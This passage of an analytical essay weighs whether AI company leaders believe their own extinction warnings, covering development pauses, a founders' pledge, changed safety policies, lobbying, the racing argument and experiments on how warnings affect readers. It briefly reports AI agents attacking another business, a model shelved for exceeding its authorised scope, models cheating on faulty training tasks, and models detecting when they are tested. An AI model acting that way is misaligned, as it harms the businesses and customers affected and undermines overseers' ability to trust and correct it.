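OpenAI describes the effects of its two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company says that new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also kept its largest planned training run on hold at the time. The pause took up only about 4 percent of a year, but the new monitoring continues, and OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. A company that wanted only publicity could have announced the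 pause without adding the monitoring.

Still, almost any company would have done something similar after its agents had attacked another business. OpenAI faced possible lawsuits, angry customers and regulators whether or not anyone there believed AI could cause human extinction. Business risk could also explain why it gave up GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished flagship model is expensive, but selling one that breaks into customers' systems would be expensive too.

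Anthropic's freeze in April is harder to explain as public relations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff were adding practice tasks faster than they could check them, and that models were learning to cheat on the faulty ones. The company stopped all changes for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of the tasks for problems. In February it had thrown away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of cheating. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

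Anthropic's April freeze preceded the summer's incidents, and the full account came out only at the end of August. Since the company paused in secret, it was probably not trying to impress the public. But a purely commercial company might also have paused, because a model that cheats in training will probably cheat customers, and better security keeps thieves from copying the model. The account also comes from Anthropic itself, which said in August that it planned to have METR independently review the later incidents, but not the April freeze.

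OpenAI announced a pause about two weeks before Anthropic announced its summer pause, as Nolan (2026) points out. A company loses less by stopping when its main rival has stopped too.

Meta's delay best shows why a delay reveals little about whether a company believes AI could cause extinction. TheWrap quotes Alexandr Wang as saying he was proud that he and Zuckerberg put off Muse to make safety "a top focus". But Zuckerberg was surprised to find other developers so full of doom. If Meta can delay a model for safety while its head rejects the gravest warnings, other companies can do so without believing them. A pause would be much stronger evidence of belief if it came before any scandal, lasted while competitors raced ahead, and let outsiders confirm what had stopped.

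### The founders' pledge

Amodei announced in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's six other co-founders would give away 80 percent of their wealth. His reason, quoted in Fore's *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (2026), was fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the IPO offer price.

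The founders' pledge isn't binding. Mother Jones' *The Anthropic IPO was a massive wealth transfer* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls such commitments "voluntary, revocable expressions". Lawyers would probably insist on that wording for any founder, however generous, but it means the pledge has so far cost the founders very little. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each* reports that each founder planned to sell shares worth about $280 million in the offering. Each will still have about $4 billion if they keep the pledge.

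Anthropic's founders will also keep their power, because a special share gives them joint control of 50.1 percent of the votes on important shareholder decisions. According to World Journal's Chinese-language report *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a founder can give away 98 percent of his ordinary shares and still help direct those votes. The pledge is therefore some evidence that greed does not motivate the founders, but it doesn't count against ambition as a motive.

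Even a completed gift would mainly be evidence of whether the founders believe what they say about inequality. Many rich people who have never worried about AI give most of their money away, and Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were already discussing which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students. The speed of the giving would be more revealing, because someone who seriously expects a catastrophe within ten years has little reason to set up a foundation that will spend the money over fifty. The founders haven't settled on dates or recipients, although KSL reports that at least one of them planned a donation within weeks of the share sale.

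Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a new fund for public benefit. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told the Associated Press he was hopeful but would wait for "some evidence of what's actually happening" (Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

### Broken promises and big commitments

Anthropic's record on its safety promises is a reason for Buchanan's caution. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company tied more capable models to stricter safeguards and promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels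 worked, and that it had defined which capabilities would require the fourth. But it hadn't published the detailed warning signs it had originally promised.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important commitment from its original policy, which was to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise required no sacrifice in 2023, when no model was dangerous enough to trigger it, and Anthropic withdrew it as such a model became more likely.

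Someone who believes the warnings could have made the same change. If Amodei thinks that stopping alone would let a less careful company overtake his, he has no reason to keep a rule that requires it. A company preparing to sell shares would also want to remove a promise that might force it to stop earning money. Either motive would lead to the same new policy, so the change isn't evidence for one over the other.

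The spending is harder to reconcile with the warnings. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres, roughly eleven times the $81 billion it raised in its record share sale. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The companies need enormous computing power to compete, and they can use some of it for safety research, but commitments this large also require revenue to keep growing quickly. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Every long-term contract it signs raises the cost of stopping, and someone who thought he might have to stop would try to keep his obligations small.

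Selling shares to the public adds to the pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that investors will complain if a rival releases a stronger model while Anthropic is being careful. The founders' votes give them some protection from this pressure. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic warns in the filing that this arrangement may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. A founder who expected to have to choose safety over profit would want this arrangement, but many founders set up the same thing simply because they like being in charge.

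Coxon spent the first day of trading at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

### Lobbying and donations

A company's response to a specific bill is a better test of its sincerity than its support for regulation in general, because a bill would impose particular burdens and the company has to say whether it accepts them.

| Bill | Company | What its leaders had said | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
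| European Union's AI Act | OpenAI | Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for licences for powerful models | In 2022 it had lobbied officials not to class general-purpose models as high-risk, *TIME* reported |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI | The same | Opposed it and said such rules should be federal |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic | Amodei had warned the Senate of serious danger within a few years | Asked for weaker enforcement before any harm occurred, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs |
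| California's SB 1047, 2024 | xAI | Musk had asked for regulation for years | Musk supported it |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Meta | Its leaders doubted the gravest warnings | Opposed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic | Amodei wanted transparency rules | Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | The same | Endorsed it |

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and made them liable for some of the harm. OpenAI opposed the bill 15 months after Altman had asked for something stricter at the federal level, where no such law was close to passing. OpenAI may sincerely have preferred one national rule to fifty state ones, but companies that dislike a state bill often say this, and saying it carries little risk of regulation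 while Congress isn't acting.

Anthropic's support caused it a little more trouble. Its opposition to the ban on state laws put it at odds with much of the industry and the White House. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) notes that Huang, whose chips Anthropic needs, publicly rebuked Amodei for calling for limits on chip exports to China. But SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Anthropic was already doing much of this.

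These bills also help test the third motive Ng alleges. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A university group that publishes a small free model has no reason to worry about either bill, but Meta, which then gave away its largest models, had reason to. Ng's suspicion fits much better with two other policies Amodei supports, limits on chip sales to China and measures against distillation, because both would hurt the Chinese companies that make many of the best free models.

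Political donations show a similar pattern. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. That donation was consistent with Anthropic's warnings, but it was about 0.025% of what the share sale raised. Brockman's support for Leading the Future is awkward for OpenAI, because he was helping to defeat state rules while Altman warned about the technology. However, an executive's private donations don't commit the company.

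Anthropic says its public-benefit fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The company itself can still lobby and make political donations.

### The racing defence

Company heads who say they fear extinction usually justify continuing to build AI by arguing that others would build it less carefully. Amodei writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and Musk gave a similar reason for founding xAI. Anthropic also argues that safety researchers need to study advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023.

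The defence is coherent, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 20 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30 percent. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 25 percent. But another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. If the hurry adds more than five percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, joining has made the world less safe. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and the people inside the race have a strong incentive to think it is small.

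Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI carry on because they haven't really absorbed the danger. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. He thinks a private company should need extraordinary confidence that there is no better way before taking that gamble. He also told Mills that Anthropic sometimes shows "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pressing on.

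A developer who sincerely believes rivals force him to race and one who uses the race as an excuse behave alike as long as the rivals keep going. If somebody offers to stop the race, the sincere developer should accept a verified limit on everyone, even if he would lose his lead, while the other should object to each proposal or support only those that keep him ahead. Amodei says his plan would let developers slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his support for it doesn't yet show which kind of developer he is. A limit that applied first to the most capable model on the market would be a harder test for the company that built it.

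Some evidence could come sooner. A company could publish the conditions under which it would slow down if its rivals did, and let outside evaluators check whether it does. Anthropic could say how it measures the "significant lead" in its current policy, and then pause when it has such a lead and its safeguards fall short. Investigators could compare what lobbyists said in private with what their employers said in public about the same bill. Internal messages, which courts sometimes make companies hand over, might show whether executives discuss the danger in private. When one developer pauses, observers can watch whether the others use the time to work on safety or to catch up.

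Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators whatever his rivals do is better evidence that he believes his warnings than his support for a joint slowdown, because it exposes Anthropic to criticism that his rivals can avoid. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the evaluators can publish what they find.

### Sincere and wrong

In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Like Ehrlich, he sincerely believed a prediction that turned out to be false.

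Coxon is in a better position than Fitzpatrick because he has worked on the systems he fears, but he could be sincerely wrong too. Suppose that researchers like him share so much reading, so many friends and such similar temperaments that they would come to believe in the danger 60 percent of the time if it were real and 40 percent of the time if it weren't. Someone who initially put the probability of the danger at 50 percent should then raise it only to 60 percent, even if certain that Coxon is sincere. His observations are better evidence than his sacrifice because other researchers can check them, including his claim to Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it.

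As with scareware, proof that a company's leaders didn't believe their own warnings wouldn't make the danger any smaller.

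## What the warnings do to their audiences

A sincere warning can still help to sell AI, because readers respond to what they read and can't see the motive behind it. A warning's effect on readers is therefore a separate question from whether companies promote fear on purpose, as Ng alleges. Researchers can study that effect with experiments much more easily than they can study motives.

### Criti-hype

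In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a seller's claims about a product's power. Vice later had him on a podcast episode about AI and extinction, which it introduced by saying that people talk about such dangers "when they're selling something".

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its sellers promise, applies the idea to "emotion AI", software sold as a way to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, a danger that depends on the software working. Campaigners had to push lawmakers to consider the harm it does when it fails, such as when it misreads a job applicant.

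Vinsel was criticising people who write about technology from outside the industry. Amodei and Wang both sell AI and criticise it, so the charge against them is more serious. The charge combines three causal claims, any of which could be true without the others: that warnings make people think AI is more powerful, that this belief brings AI companies money or influence, and that people then pay less attention to the harm AI already does.

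### Do warnings make AI seem more powerful?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few opening lines. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

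The headlines about existential danger raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June, each about a fifteenth of the scale's range. When the June participants used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

Warnings do seem to make AI look more dangerous, but customers want to know whether it is useful. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked about both in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risks, including one that said AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but their expectations about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed.

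Hou and colleagues also calculated how strong this evidence was. The answers on safety testing were about 37 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The answers on replacing human work were seven times more likely if opinions had stayed the same. The results on whether people would lose control of AI were inconclusive.

This is a problem for the theory of criti-hype, because readers who had just read that AI could rival nuclear weapons were no more likely to think it could replace their doctor. But 97 people is a small sample, and Hou and colleagues only compared their answers before and after reading. They also asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which may account for some of the change.

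Another 718 participants read neutral articles about AI, written either in language that made it sound human, such as "how they think", or in plainer language. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. At least after a single reading, the content of a text seems to matter more than the human-sounding words that critics often blame for exaggerated ideas about AI.

Hearing the arguments in person may have a stronger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a public event at Harvard, 60 percent of the attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. The paper's likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for this result matches nine increases and no decreases, so the 60 percent was apparently nine people out of 15. The attendees had also chosen to come, and 96 percent of those who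 answered both surveys agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a national poll.

### Does fear bring money or influence?

For more than twenty years, sociologists have studied how expectations about a technology attract resources to it. An essay published by 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, describes how collective excitement about an invention draws in money and people and pressures everyone to act quickly. It is less clear whether dread has the same effect.

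Among the general public, it seems to have the opposite effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that Americans who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. The questions covered developing, funding and banning AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. The good news increased support for government subsidies for adopting AI and reduced support for regulation. Neither team tested extinction warnings by executives, but their results suggest that an optimistic message would better serve a company seeking public money.

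Scientists react to the mention of danger too. In a survey described in *Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities*, 50 percent of respondents favoured a temporary federal ban on generative AI when the question didn't stress its threats, and 55 percent did when it did stress them. When respondents could also choose moderate regulation, support for a ban was lower, but mentioning threats raised it from 8 to 28 percent. Few companies would want more support for a ban among people who might advise the government.

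Support for regulation could still help a large company if the rules hurt its rivals more, but extinction is a poor subject for building public demand for them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last of six themes. This method only ranks the messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked ones may still persuade some people. The researchers want the public to demand action on AI risks, including extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

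Investors may respond differently, but the researchers in these experiments didn't ask participants whether a warning would make them buy shares. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, despite 93 pages of risk factors in the prospectus. The warnings evidently didn't deter every investor, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for with a more optimistic prospectus. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long and alarming forecast called *Situational Awareness* in 2024 and then founded an investment fund that bets on AI. However, his investors may have been attracted by the forecast of rapid progress rather than by the warnings.

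### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a few weeks after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial against such warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru made a similar complaint that month and added that some of the people giving the warnings were investing heavily in AI companies.

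Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind these complaints as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians aim their proposals at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI causes today.
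3. Therefore, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI causes today.

They find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They think executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, as executives were in the tobacco and energy industries, where companies usually played down dangers.

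Swoboda and colleagues also see little sign that companies routinely respond to present problems by talking about future ones. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks.

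They object to premise 2, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that worry about one danger of AI can spread to others. They allow for some conflict. For example, removing prejudice from training data may be urgent for someone concerned with present harms but nearly useless against a superintelligence.

This analysis makes a stronger case that evidence of distraction is missing than that distraction doesn't happen. California passed laws on deepfakes, but it might have passed more if legislators hadn't spent months on SB 1047. Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute is another reason for some caution.

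The warnings may be more likely to distract people whose job is to choose what to study. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention instead of products that are hurting people now. A researcher who spends three years on superintelligence has three fewer years to study faulty welfare software.

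### What readers worry about afterwards

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether ordinary readers become less concerned about present harms after seeing headlines about existential danger. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing such harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The changes below are relative to people who read no headlines.

| What participants rated, for present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
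|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, so they raised the p-values to compensate.

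Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce, although only the first is clearly more than chance. The one decrease is a fall of 0.42 points in how serious people in the May experiment thought the impact of present harms would be. This fall missed the threshold by a thousandth. The larger June experiment found a slight rise, but its published figures are compatible with a true fall of up to about 0.2 points. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

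These experiments measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, and years of headlines might have a different effect. Rating scales also let people give every danger a high score, whereas editors have to choose what goes on the front page and legislators have to choose which bill to take up first. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, which are closer to that kind of choice, but the main article doesn't report those results.

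Online searches are a rough guide to what people pay attention to outside an experiment. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The public still noticed a present harm after two years of prominent warnings about extinction.

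### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested how a source's credibility affects persuasion. They gave students identical articles on subjects such as atomic submarines, but told some that the author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others that the article came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. At first, many more students changed their minds when they thought Oppenheimer was the author. A month later, the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument better than its source.

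It isn't obvious whose warnings about AI should be the most persuasive. An executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interests, which usually makes a speaker more credible, unless the audience takes the warning for an advertisement. In surveys from five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42 percent of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. Academics may not have much of an advantage over executives. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, and that this didn't improve between 2024 and 2025.

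*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close to testing the speaker's influence. AI experts each read one of four texts: a passage by Stuart Russell (who wrote a leading AI textbook), an excerpt from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, or a *Wired* article that doesn't mention existential risk. But the passages make different arguments, so a difference in the experts' reactions could come from the argument or from the author.

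None of these AI studies kept the warning the same and changed only the name on it, so they can't show whether people believe Amodei more readily than Bengio or Coxon. Testing this would be cheap. Researchers could attribute the same paragraph to each of the three, ask readers about the danger, regulation and buying AI shares, and repeat the questions a month later to see whether the effect of the name had worn off.

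### From statement to headline

News coverage mixes fear of AI with awe. For *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) collected 91 articles that mentioned ChatGPT in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* and in *The Economist* up to May 2023, and examined the 55 that touched on education. She found that 27 of them featured AI's overwhelming capabilities, 19 featured vulnerability, fear and existential risk, and 18 featured job losses. She argues that hype about AI typically combines excitement and dread, much as Vinsel's idea would predict.

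Her sample is small and limited to education, and it ends just before the statement on extinction was published. She counted themes rather than speakers, so we can't tell from her figures whether journalists quote company heads more often than independent scientists. She does note that the experts' credibility suffered when scientists and chief executives said publicly that they mistrusted their own inventions.

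Warnings often lose their conditions and qualifications before they reach readers. One Associated Press story included the condition on Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet, and another left it out. A headline presented Harari's remark about cows as a warning from Goenka. These are individual cases, and finding out how common they are would require tracing a large sample of statements from the original words to the headlines.

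Summaries of research on the warnings can drop its qualifications in the same way. The University of Zurich announced Hoes and Gilardi's results as showing that awareness of present threats "persists even when people are confronted with apocalyptic warnings". That sentence leaves out the near miss in the May experiment. Hoes was more careful, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

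Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw only headlines and opening lines, which is all that many people read of a news story. A further experiment could measure how much of the alarm comes from leaving out Amodei's condition. One group would see a headline such as "AI could take over the internet within a year" and another would see the same headline with the condition included.
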